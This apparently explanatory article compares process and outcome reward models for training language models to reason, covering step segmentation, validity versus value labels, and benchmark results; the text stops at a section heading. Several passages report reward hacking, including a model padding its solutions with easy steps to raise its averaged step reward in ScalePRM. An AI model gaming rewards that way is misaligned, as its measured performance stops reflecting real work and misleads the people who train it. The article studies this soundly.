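# Do process reward models need a defined reasoning step? Step-level and token-level training signals compared

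## What a process reward model scores, and where steps come in

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, current models usually write out their working before answering. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that reads this working and scores each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to steer a search, or to train the model that wrote the working. Each use requires a way to tell where one step ends and the next begins, but researchers disagree about whether developers need to define those boundaries explicitly.

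### One reward for a whole answer

The simplest way to train a model to reason scores only the final answer. The model generates a complete response, called a rollout, and a program compares its final answer with the known solution. Reinforcement learning then makes the tokens of successful rollouts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large training run of this kind. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models, including PRMs, for this run because they had observed reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means that a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better.

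The weakness of the method shows in its update rule. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic form as

$$(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline (roughly, what the model normally earns on that problem) and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single number multiplies the contribution of every token in it.

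GRPO, a widely used training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts that mean from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the two right answers gets about +1.7 and every token of the six wrong ones gets about −0.6. If a wrong answer has twenty lines and the only error is in the last, the tokens in the correct lines still get −0.6.

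Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure, and it gets harder as answers get longer. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts the length of an answer at about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Zhang calls splitting credit equally across an answer a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers.

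Ideally, each token or step would instead have its own advantage. In the standard notation, which Zhang also uses, $V(s)$ is the expected reward from a prefix $s$ (the problem plus everything written so far), and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after the model adds $a$ to that prefix. The advantage of $a$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $V(s)$ is the model's chance of getting the answer right from $s$.

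### Outcome and process reward models

Reward models for reasoning began as a way of choosing between answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each training problem, labelled each answer by whether its final number was right, and trained a model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 answers to each problem and kept the one the model ranked highest, a procedure now called best-of-N. This kind of model is called an outcome reward model (ORM). Its labels are easy to produce, but Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that an answer that reaches the right number through flawed reasoning also gets a positive label.

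A PRM learns from labels on the steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that takes a solution and returns a list of pairs, each containing a stretch of the text and its reward. By this definition, an ORM is a PRM with one very long step. The definition also makes the segmentation, the rule that divides the text, part of the PRM. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar practical point, that building a PRM requires reliable step labels and a clear definition of a step.

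ORMs and PRMs differ in their labels, not in how many scores they produce. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained made a prediction after every token, but it was still an ORM because every prediction had the same target, the correctness of the final answer.

### Steps as lines: the experiments of 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. The researchers treated each newline-separated line of the model's reasoning as one action in the reinforcement-learning sense. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first line with a "major mistake", meaning that the line stated something incorrect or that it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without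 undoing that step". Lines before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked line and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Both of their reward models made a prediction after each line. The ORM was trained to predict whether the solution would eventually reach the right answer, and the PRM was trained to predict whether the lines so far were correct.

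The two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer error rates. The most outcome-based method started from a model prompted with five worked examples, sampled solutions, and trained on those with the right final answer. Its process-based counterpart trained on the human-written solutions in the dataset. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the error rate was 23.5% for the outcome-based method and 22.3% for the process-based one. When an ORM chose among the samples, the rates were 16.6% and 14.8%.

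The methods differed in how often they reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues took the solutions with correct final answers and counted how many contained at least one wrong step. The lowest rate they report is 12.4% for reinforcement learning directly on final answers and 3.8% for process-based methods. In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and multiplies by two days to get the right answer, 12.

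The model with 12.4% reasoning error had never trained on human-written reasoning, while the model with 3.8% had. When Uesato and colleagues applied the same final-answer training to a model that had first learned from the human solutions, and used an ORM to choose among its samples, the reasoning error was 3.7%. The human grading was also noisy. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both graders had to flag an error and rises to 22.8% if only one did. The experiment therefore supports the view that a model needs some exposure to judgements about steps, from demonstrations or from a reward model, to reason soundly, but it does not show that rewarding final answers harms reasoning that was already good.

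Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often than with its own training labels (85% versus 77%, averaged over all steps). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing the solution with it. Training against the ORM instead of the raw final-answer check cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, which fits that explanation. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

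Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems from the competition-level MATH dataset, and about eighty times as many step labels. Before collecting any labels, they created the step boundaries by fine-tuning the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, to put each step on its own line. They intended this only to make the steps easy to parse, not to teach the generator any new skill.

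Human labellers then marked each line positive, negative or neutral. According to the instructions, a neutral line is reasonable, correct and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily. A positive line meets these criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other line is negative. Read literally, these rules make a step's label depend partly on its size, since a correct line with too much computation to check easily would count as negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

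Labelling stopped at the first incorrect step. This simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because process labels then add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect solution and no extra information about a correct one. The PRM learned to predict the label after the last token of each line.

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and a reward model chose one per problem. Lightman and colleagues report in the 2024 conference version that the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. Majority voting was correct on 69.6%.

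The two reward models were trained on different data. The ORM's set was an order of magnitude larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that the researchers had selected for labelling because earlier versions of the PRM scored them highly. To remove this confound, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the form of supervision. Process supervision gave better results at every quantity of data. They attributed this to credit assignment, since outcome labels don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. They attributed the near-tie in the DeepMind study to its small number of step labels. They never trained the generator against either reward model, so their result applies to choosing between finished solutions and doesn't show which signal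 is better for training a model.

### Four jobs for one line break

In both experiments a step was a line, and neither team had to say much about why. But the line break served several purposes at once. The table shows an incorrect solution to the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 20, whose answer is 210. The last column gives invented counts of how often a model would reach 210 if it restarted eight times from the end of each line.

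| Line | Text | Correct so far? | Restarts reaching 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pair the numbers from both ends: 1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on. Each pair makes 21. | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | There are 20 such pairs. | No | 2 of 8 |
| 3 | 20 × 21 = 420. | No | 1 of 8 |
| 4 | The answer is 420. | No | 0 of 8 |

What an annotator labels depends on where the solution is divided into steps. With the current line breaks, an annotator can approve the pairing in line 1 and reject the count in line 2. If the two lines were merged, the whole step would get one negative label, including the good idea in line 1. Line 3 is also awkward to label, because it multiplies correctly from a wrong starting point. For this reason, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define their labels by the position of the first error, after which the meaning of a "correct step" may become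 ambiguous.

They also determine where a score appears. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the process reward as zero everywhere except at delimiters, such as newlines. The solution above has four such places, but would have only one if the same words were written as an unbroken paragraph.

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores, and the step breaks determine how many scores there are. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which treats the total as the probability that every step is correct. Four sound lines scored at 0.95 each give a total of 0.81, but the same argument written in eight lines with the same score on each gives 0.66. Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias against solutions with more steps, though it hardly mattered in their test, where the product gave 78.2%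 and the minimum score gave 77.6%. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the minimum, which is 0.95 for both versions. Averaging has a worse problem, because a model in training can raise its average by adding easy steps, as happened in the experiments of *ScalePRM* (2025).

Finally, a step is the unit a system uses to search or assign credit. In one of their training methods, Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and continued from that line. With a decent PRM, the candidate "There are 10 such pairs" would have scored higher than line 2 above.

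To assign credit, the process-supervised version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* puts a reward at the last token of each step, normalises the rewards, and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards at or after its position. Suppose the four lines get normalised rewards of +0.5, −1.2, −0.6 and −0.6. Tokens in line 1 then receive −1.9, tokens in line 2 receive −2.4, and those in lines 3 and 4 receive −1.2 and −0.6. Line 1 is correct, but its tokens are still penalised heavily for the later lines, though less than the tokens in line 2, which contains the mistake. Splitting or merging lines would change the number of terms in the sums and which tokens share a total.

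One newline can do all four jobs, but nothing forces it to. A team could label whole paragraphs and search by sentence, for instance.

### Validity and value

The last two columns of the table show validity and value. Validity is whether a human or model judge would rule the reasoning so far correct. Value is the probability that a given model, continuing from that point, reaches the correct final answer. After line 2 the reasoning is invalid, but its value is about a quarter because the model sometimes goes back and recounts the pairs. Valid reasoning can also have a low value. A solution that starts by adding the numbers one at a time has made no mistake, but a model prone to arithmetic slips may rarely reach the correct answer from there. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats both cases as label noise, where a wrong step gets a high score because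 the model later corrects itself, or a correct step gets a low score because the model later fails.

Whether this is noise depends on what the score is for. Wang and colleagues deliberately score value, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimate it by having a model complete the solution from that step several times (eight in their experiments). Their "soft" label is the fraction of completions that succeed, and their "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. Line 2 above would get a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a flawless step. The method is appealing because it needs no human annotators, only problems with known answers.

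The literature calls both kinds of model PRMs, which causes much confusion. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* for keeping the name for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and calling the others value models. To measure the effect of the choice of label, they labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling completions and once by asking a language model to judge each step. They then tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on correct ones.

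On grade-school problems, the value labels had an F1 of 74.0, against 60.9 for the judge's labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH the order reversed, with 19.8 for the value labels and 36.1 for the judge's, and a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 44.3. This fits the warning from Uesato and colleagues. A wrong step in easy arithmetic nearly always ruins the answer, so value is a good proxy for validity there, but it becomes a worse one as the problems get harder. The ranking changed again when the task was to pick the best of eight answers. Value labels were slightly ahead at 65.9% and human labels were last at 64.9%, but a majority vote beat them all at 66.2%.

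Value, unlike validity, also depends on the model. Line 2 is wrong regardless of the model, but its value is higher for a model that habitually checks its work, and that value shifts as training changes the model. The DeepMind annotators' "major mistake" falls between validity and value, since half of its definition concerns whether the correct solution is still within reach, with no solver specified.

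Only one of the two quantities requires segments that contain a complete claim. If the solution stops partway through line 2, after the words "There are", a judge has no claim to assess yet, but the model's chance of reaching 210 is still defined, as it is after every other token.

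## Why some hold that steps must be defined, and why that is hard

The basic argument for defining steps is that correctness is a property of claims and inferences, and a single token is seldom either. The kinds of error that annotators look for support this argument. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists four: mathematical errors such as wrong calculations, logical errors such as invalid deductions, conceptual errors such as a misapplied concept, and completeness errors such as a missing condition or justification. To spot an invalid deduction, a judge has to see both the premises and the conclusion. A missing justification is even harder to attach to a token, because the gap appears only once the writer has moved on.

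Judging each step also locates errors that a check on the final answer misses. Zheng and colleagues examined ProcessBench solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce all of these flawed solutions, including the wrong steps.

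### A record that people can check

OpenAI also argued, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that process supervision trains a model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse, because each step gets its own feedback. Outcome supervision can reward a process that nobody would approve of and that is harder to scrutinise. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, a drawback known as an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a negative alignment tax in this case, since the process-supervised reward model also picked correct answers more often.

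That last result covered only mathematics, and OpenAI said that nobody knew how far it would generalise. The claim that process supervision makes a model's own reasoning more acceptable to humans was a prediction, because Lightman and colleagues, whose experiments OpenAI was describing, never trained the generator against the reward model.

Still, a reader can dispute a step verdict that "There are 20 such pairs" is false, but will find little to dispute in a token score of −0.3 on the word "such". Some recent PRMs go further and write out their reasons. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, object that PRMs that output only a score don't explain why a step is wrong. Their model first writes an analysis of the step. It reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose and the source of its data, checks that it fits with what came before, and verifies the calculation.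 Then it answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct.

R-PRM was first trained on analyses written by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which produced four for each labelled step in PRM800K. Only analyses whose verdict matched the human label were kept. A second round of training taught R-PRM to prefer analyses that ended in the right verdict. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 65.2 after the first round and 70.4 after the second, compared with 56.5 for a model that had the same starting point and human labels but was trained to score steps directly.

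R-PRM achieves this gain with more computation, since it writes ten analyses for every step and averages the verdicts, and it raises more false alarms. On Omni-MATH it located the error in 55.5% of flawed solutions, against 29.8% for the direct scorer, but it cleared only 65.6% of the correct ones, against 86.1%. A Qwen PRM that outputs scores directly also did well, reaching 73.5, though it used about 1.8 million training samples, against 289,000 in R-PRM's first round. Written analysis seems to make better use of scarce labels, and a person can check it. But it needs a step to analyse, so it depends on the segmentation as much as any other judge does.

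### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek's researchers tried a PRM early in the development of R1 and gave it up. They describe the attempt in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and raise three objections:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step explicitly in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic annotation may not be good enough, and human annotation doesn't scale.
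- A PRM that is itself a model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training pipeline.

They still credit PRMs with a good ability to rerank a model's best answers and to assist guided search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, they found the advantages limited compared with the extra computation. They add that their failure doesn't imply that the approach can't produce good reasoning models.

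This passage is a thin basis for a verdict on PRMs, though people often cite it as one. It gives no figures and doesn't describe how the researchers divided the reasoning into steps, so readers can't tell which of the three problems mattered most. Only the difficulty of defining a step concerns segmentation. Reward hacking isn't specific to steps, since *DeepSeek-R1* also gives it as the reason for avoiding outcome-based neural reward models on reasoning tasks.

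Judging correctness is difficult, at least for people. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise for ProcessBench, but the annotators hesitated over competition problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more checked it if they disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the first error only 47.8% of the time.

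Automatic annotation has worked better than DeepSeek's objection suggests. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), people checked the step labels that three language models produced, along with the models' reasons for them. They accepted 66.8% of GPT-4o's judgements and 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but 96.3% of those from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If that holds for other kinds of problem, a strong enough model removes much of the second objection but not the first, because the stretch of text it judges must still be defined.

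DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a partial answer. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, but the search still failed, for reasons other than unclear step boundaries. The space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess positions, a cap on how far each branch could extend left the model stuck in local optima, and the value model that guided the search was hard to train.

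### Steps outside ordinary mathematics

DeepSeek's phrase "general reasoning" matters because a line of algebra is an unusually convenient unit to treat as a step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call rigid segmentation, the practice of cutting reasoning at newlines or other fixed delimiters. They argue that it imposes an artificial structure and can lead a PRM to penalise a valid partial step because the cut fell in an awkward place.

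Their main example is computer code. A short function that adds up the positive numbers in a list sets a total to zero, opens a loop over the list, tests whether each number is positive, adds it to the total if so, and returns the total. A judge who sees only the first two lines has a zero total and a loop with no body, which isn't yet a working program. Scoring every line therefore produces noise, while scoring only whole functions gives up most of the detail that made a PRM attractive. According to the survey, the field has no principled way to determine where a logical thought begins and ends, so developers often have to redefine steps for each new domain, which makes PRMs harder to transfer than ORMs.

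The survey argues this from examples and contains no experiment that measures how much harm badly placed step boundaries do. It also doesn't conclude that steps are a mistake. It mainly favors having models learn where the boundaries are, although it suggests that the field might eventually do without discrete segments.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report more discouraging results in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They built two sets of artificial puzzles. In the first, a prompt lists price relations between restaurant dishes, such as two poke bowls costing 18 dollars more than a carbonara, and asks for the price of one dish. In the second, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. About half the puzzles in each set have no valid derivation, in which case the model should say so.

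Reinforcement learning on final answers (GRPO) failed badly on the price puzzles. All three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, ended up answering "Unknown" to everything, which is right half the time. None of the process rewards that Liu and colleagues tried gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either set, even though the task looks ideal for rewards that could credit partial progress. These rewards differed in where they divided the reasoning (at sentence boundaries, newlines or explicit step tags), which tokens received the reward, and where the reward came from (a language model acting as judge, a rule that matched the intermediate values, or heuristics based on the model's uncertainty).

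Process rewards failed on the price puzzles even though the steps were about as well defined as steps can be. The model was instructed to put one derivation in each pair of tags, giving one dish and its price. The failure therefore doesn't prove that segmentation was the problem. Liu and colleagues blame the difficulty of designing a suitable reward for each step and the fact that any plausible reward was specific to one task. They mention the experiments in a short appendix without numbers, so a different implementation might have worked.

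The method that did work used no step scores. Liu and colleagues added a complete correct derivation to each group of sampled answers, so the model always had at least one good example to learn from. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the price puzzles rose from 50.0% to 99.3%, though the other two models reached only 60.6% and 65.7%. A full derivation carries plenty of information about the process, and training can use it without dividing it into steps.

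### Where the cuts fall in real text

Many systems treat a double line break as the end of a step, but the use of line breaks is a matter of style that varies between models. In solutions from their twelve generators, Zheng and colleagues found that some models used double line breaks so often that many steps were short and logically incomplete, while others used them so sparingly that one paragraph held several parts of the argument. The same annotation rules would therefore have applied to different amounts of reasoning, depending on the model.

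To address this, they divided every solution into steps again. They replaced all the line breaks in a solution with spaces and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new double line breaks without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so they removed any solution whose final answer had changed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, reports the same inconsistency and a similar remedy. A manual check of 360 samples found that the reformatting made the steps more even in size and left fewer of them logically incomplete.

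This is encouraging for those who want explicit steps, because it shows that an ordinary language model can divide a solution well enough for experts to label it. But it also means that a ProcessBench score measures how well a PRM judges solutions that another model has already divided into steps. A PRM in use may have to work with the raw line breaks, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse it does on those.

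Recutting also requires the text to exist already. That suits annotation and choosing between complete answers, but a search that picks the best next step needs to detect where a step ends while the generator is still writing. One fix is to train the generator to mark its own steps, as Lightman and colleagues did with newlines. Yang and colleagues did the same for long reasoning by having a language model recut about 2,000 solutions and fine-tuning a generator on the result. This doesn't help someone who wants to score the output of a model they can't retrain.

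Cuts can also fall in the middle of an argument. Yang and colleagues complain that double line breaks damage the coherence of steps. For example, a standard proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that √2 equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms. If the line breaks there, the judge receives a step that consists of a false statement. The step is good only because a contradiction follows several lines later. A judge who has seen many proofs will recognise the move, but the label then depends on a guess about where the argument is going, not just on whether a claim is true.

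Longer steps avoid this problem, but they mix right and wrong claims. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The next step begins with the true observation that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but wrongly concludes from it that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two sides have opposite signs. It then correctly substitutes 208° into this false identity and gets cos(−28°). Annotators could give this step only one label, and they marked it wrong. If a developer used that label as a training reward, it would penalize the true observation and the correct substitution along with the false identity.

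Splitting the solution into smaller steps would isolate the identity, but the substitution would then become its own step, and it is unclear how to label a correct operation on a false premise. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error, and ProcessBench does not label later steps.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

Stopping at the first error made sense when a mistake usually ruined the rest of the solution, but reasoning models often recover. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a passage in which a model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges it into a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the original equation. During training, the model began to use "wait" much more often when it reflected on its work. A model can abandon such a passage even if nothing in it is false, and a line like "Wait, wait. Wait." contains no mathematical claim.

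Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle this. They assembled two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set, every step was correct. In the other, the solutions contained mistakes that later steps corrected. They measured how often three PRMs classified the solutions as correct.

| PRM | No errors along the way | Errors made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
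| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the drop is a failure depends on what the PRM is used for. A PRM used to find the first error should flag every solution in the second set, because each one contains an error. But flagging them throws away correct answers when the goal is to choose the best of several.

Yang and colleagues responded with two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on earlier errors, without correcting them or trying something new, counts as incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach counts as correct. Suppose a solution for adding the numbers from 1 to 20 starts with the mistaken claim that there are 20 pairs, multiplies 20 by 21 to get 420, and then corrects the count to 10 pairs, giving 210. The multiplication gets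 a negative label, even though 20 × 21 is 420, and the correction gets a positive one.

The rules settle how to label a clear correction, but real reasoning can be messier. In one of Yang and colleagues' own examples, a chord AB cuts off an arc of 120°, and a point C lies on that arc. The model gives the angle ACB as 60°, writes "Wait, no" and that the angle isn't necessarily 60°, then returns to 60° after more reasoning. The correct value is 120°, because C lies on the shorter arc and the angle spans the longer one. The retraction was therefore justified, even though the conclusion was wrong. If both fall in the same step, one label has to cover them. If they fall in separate steps, the retraction should probably get a positive label, though it neither corrects the mistake nor offers a new approach.

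Yang and colleagues used o1 to label 1.7 million samples under these rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. It identified correct and incorrect steps with an F1 of 0.83, against 0.77 for the best other PRM. Some of this lead probably comes from the test, because its solutions came from the same generator as the training data and o1 helped to label them. When the PRMs chose among 64 answers to each MATH problem, the new one picked a correct answer for 81.6% of problems and the runner-up for 77.8%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition, it only tied with Math-Shepherd at 26.7%.

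The better test of the labelling rules comes from Yang and colleagues, who changed only how much of each solution they used. When they cut the same solutions off at the first error, the PRM's accuracy in choosing among 64 candidate answers on MATH was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% when all steps were labelled. When they added more truncated solutions until the number of step labels matched, accuracy also reached 79.2%. On AIME, the full labels were ahead by one or two problems. Labelling the steps after an error therefore seems mainly to get more training signal out of each solution, and it doesn't clearly produce a better PRM when solutions are plentiful.

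Labelling steps by value doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the labels then depend on which mistakes the model completing the solution can recover from. Yang and colleagues had two models complete the same 1,000 solutions from every step, and marked a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. The two models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. DeepSeek's researchers say in the *Nature* supplement that length also makes it harder to predict the final reward from a partial answer, because a model that writes at length is more likely to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

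Steps also get longer when the reasoning is long. Yang and colleagues merged related sentences to keep the number of steps manageable. Their generator's solutions to AIME problems averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step, which is longer than many complete solutions to grade-school problems. A verdict on a step this long locates an error only roughly, since most of the sentences in the step may be fine.

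In one small test, the exact choice of step boundary made very little difference to the final result. Yang and colleagues took long solutions from a model they hadn't trained and divided them in two ways, at double line breaks and at words that signal reflection. They then had four PRMs choose among ten answers to each AIME problem. Changing the method never moved a PRM's accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points, which is one problem out of 30. This supports the view that any workable boundary will do. But the researchers ranked each answer by the score of its last step alone, so the placement of earlier boundaries could have little effect on the ranking.

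### Turning step scores into one score

Most ways of ranking answers use all the steps, and under the product rule of Lightman and colleagues, the number of steps a solution is split into can reverse a ranking. If a PRM gives every step 0.95, a solution split into 4 steps scores 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, but the same text split into 12 steps scores 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. A competing solution with 4 steps at 0.90 each scores 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66, so it loses to the 4-step version but beats the 12-step version. Under the minimum rule, it loses to both versions, with a score of 0.90 against 0.95.

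The example's result depends mostly on the assumption that a step gets the same score regardless of its size. But a short step has less room for error than a long one. If each score were an accurate probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, cutting each of the 4 steps into 3 equally risky pieces would raise the scores to about 0.983, the cube root of 0.95. The product of the 12 scores would still be 0.81, but the minimum would rise from 0.95 to 0.98, so the minimum would depend on how the steps are cut and the product would not.

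Real scores also vary from step to step. If they scatter evenly and independently between 0.90 and 1.00, the lowest of 12 scores is usually a little below the lowest of 4. The table shows the totals under all three assumptions, with averages in the last row.

| Assumption about the step scores | Product, 4 steps | Product, 12 steps | Minimum, 4 steps | Minimum, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step gets 0.95, whatever its size | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
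| Smaller steps get accurately higher scores | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Scores scatter between 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The minimum is therefore the safer choice when a PRM gives every harmless line about the same score, but it ignores doubt that accumulates across steps. Twelve steps at 0.80 each get the same score as a single step at 0.80, while their product is only 0.07. A similar choice arises in training, where PURE, a method described in the survey, replaces the sum of the step rewards with a form of their minimum.

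Neither rule suits reasoning that corrects itself. If a model makes a mistake in step 3 and repairs it in step 9, a good PRM will score step 3 near zero, and the product and the minimum will both stay near zero however well the solution ends. Yang and colleagues rank answers by the last step's score instead, which lets a corrected solution score well and keeps the number of steps from affecting the calculation. However, the whole ranking then depends on one score, which has to account for everything that happened earlier.

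## Step boundaries set by rule, by task or by model uncertainty

Despite these difficulties, a developer can build a PRM without a theory of what a reasoning step is. On this pragmatic view, boundaries only have to be easy to find and frequent enough to separate the good parts of a solution from the bad ones, and experiments can test whether some boundaries work better than others. The best evidence for this view is that such PRMs work. For example, the line breaks that separate steps in PRM800K weren't based on a theory, but the PRM trained on them still beat an ORM.

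### Newlines, full stops and length limits

The simplest boundaries come from formatting. *PDCR* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, splits reasoning into steps at newlines or sentence-ending punctuation. It uses this rule for simplicity and for a fair comparison with PACR, an earlier method. In one set of results, outcome-only GRPO scored 58.3, PACR 58.5 and PDCR 59.1. Because PACR and PDCR use the same kind of boundary, the 0.6 difference between them can't come from better segmentation.

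*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) uses a slightly more careful rule that cuts at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then limits how short or long a piece can be. This rule scored 61.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 58.7% for windows of a fixed number of tokens, which can cut through the middle of a sentence. Having a language model find the boundaries by meaning scored 61.6% but raised the training time from 19 hours to 35. The three scores differ by less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, so the fixed windows lowered the score surprisingly little.

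The main weakness of formatting rules in training is that the model controls the formatting. The model in *ScalePRM* padded its solutions with easy steps even though the step average made up only 40% of its reward. This reward gave the worst results of those compared, although the training reward kept rising.

### Units that come with the task

Some tasks have natural step boundaries. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence. Each step consists of some reasoning followed by one action, either a search or an answer, and the action marks the end of the step.

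A language model judges each step against yes-or-no criteria drawn from evidence-based medicine, and the step's place in the task determines which criteria apply. The first step should pose a clear clinical question, and a search should find relevant evidence. After the search, the model being judged should appraise the evidence and apply it to the patient. The answer step should review the reasoning as a whole.

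The researchers compared three kinds of reward by average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0% with outcome rewards alone, 41.5% with an added process reward for the whole episode, and 47.8% with an added process reward for each step. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.5%, 56.8% and 61.2%. When the models first learned from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, adding step rewards improved on outcome rewards alone by only 1.1 and 2.1 points. The step-level version also compares each step with others taken in a similar situation, so the step boundaries may not explain all of the improvement.

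Laboratory protocols divide into steps even more cleanly. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) treats each operation as a step and records it as an action, an object and parameters. A step might be to spin a sample at a given speed for ten minutes. Because the PRM checks the steps before anyone runs the experiment, it usually has no outcome from which to estimate their value and has to judge their validity instead.

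Even when step boundaries are clear, a step can't always be judged in isolation, because an operation that looks sensible can rely on a condition that no earlier step established. BioPRM therefore combines a representation of the text up to the end of the step with one of the complete protocol. On 2,649 test protocols, averaging 4.4 steps each, it detected faulty steps with an F1 of 76.9, while the best general-purpose model reached 57.7. At the level of whole protocols, BioPRM reached 84.1 and an ORM 80.2. The researchers created the errors by altering protocols and trained BioPRM on errors of the same kind, which partly explains its lead over models without such training.

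### AdaptiveStep: cutting where the model is unsure

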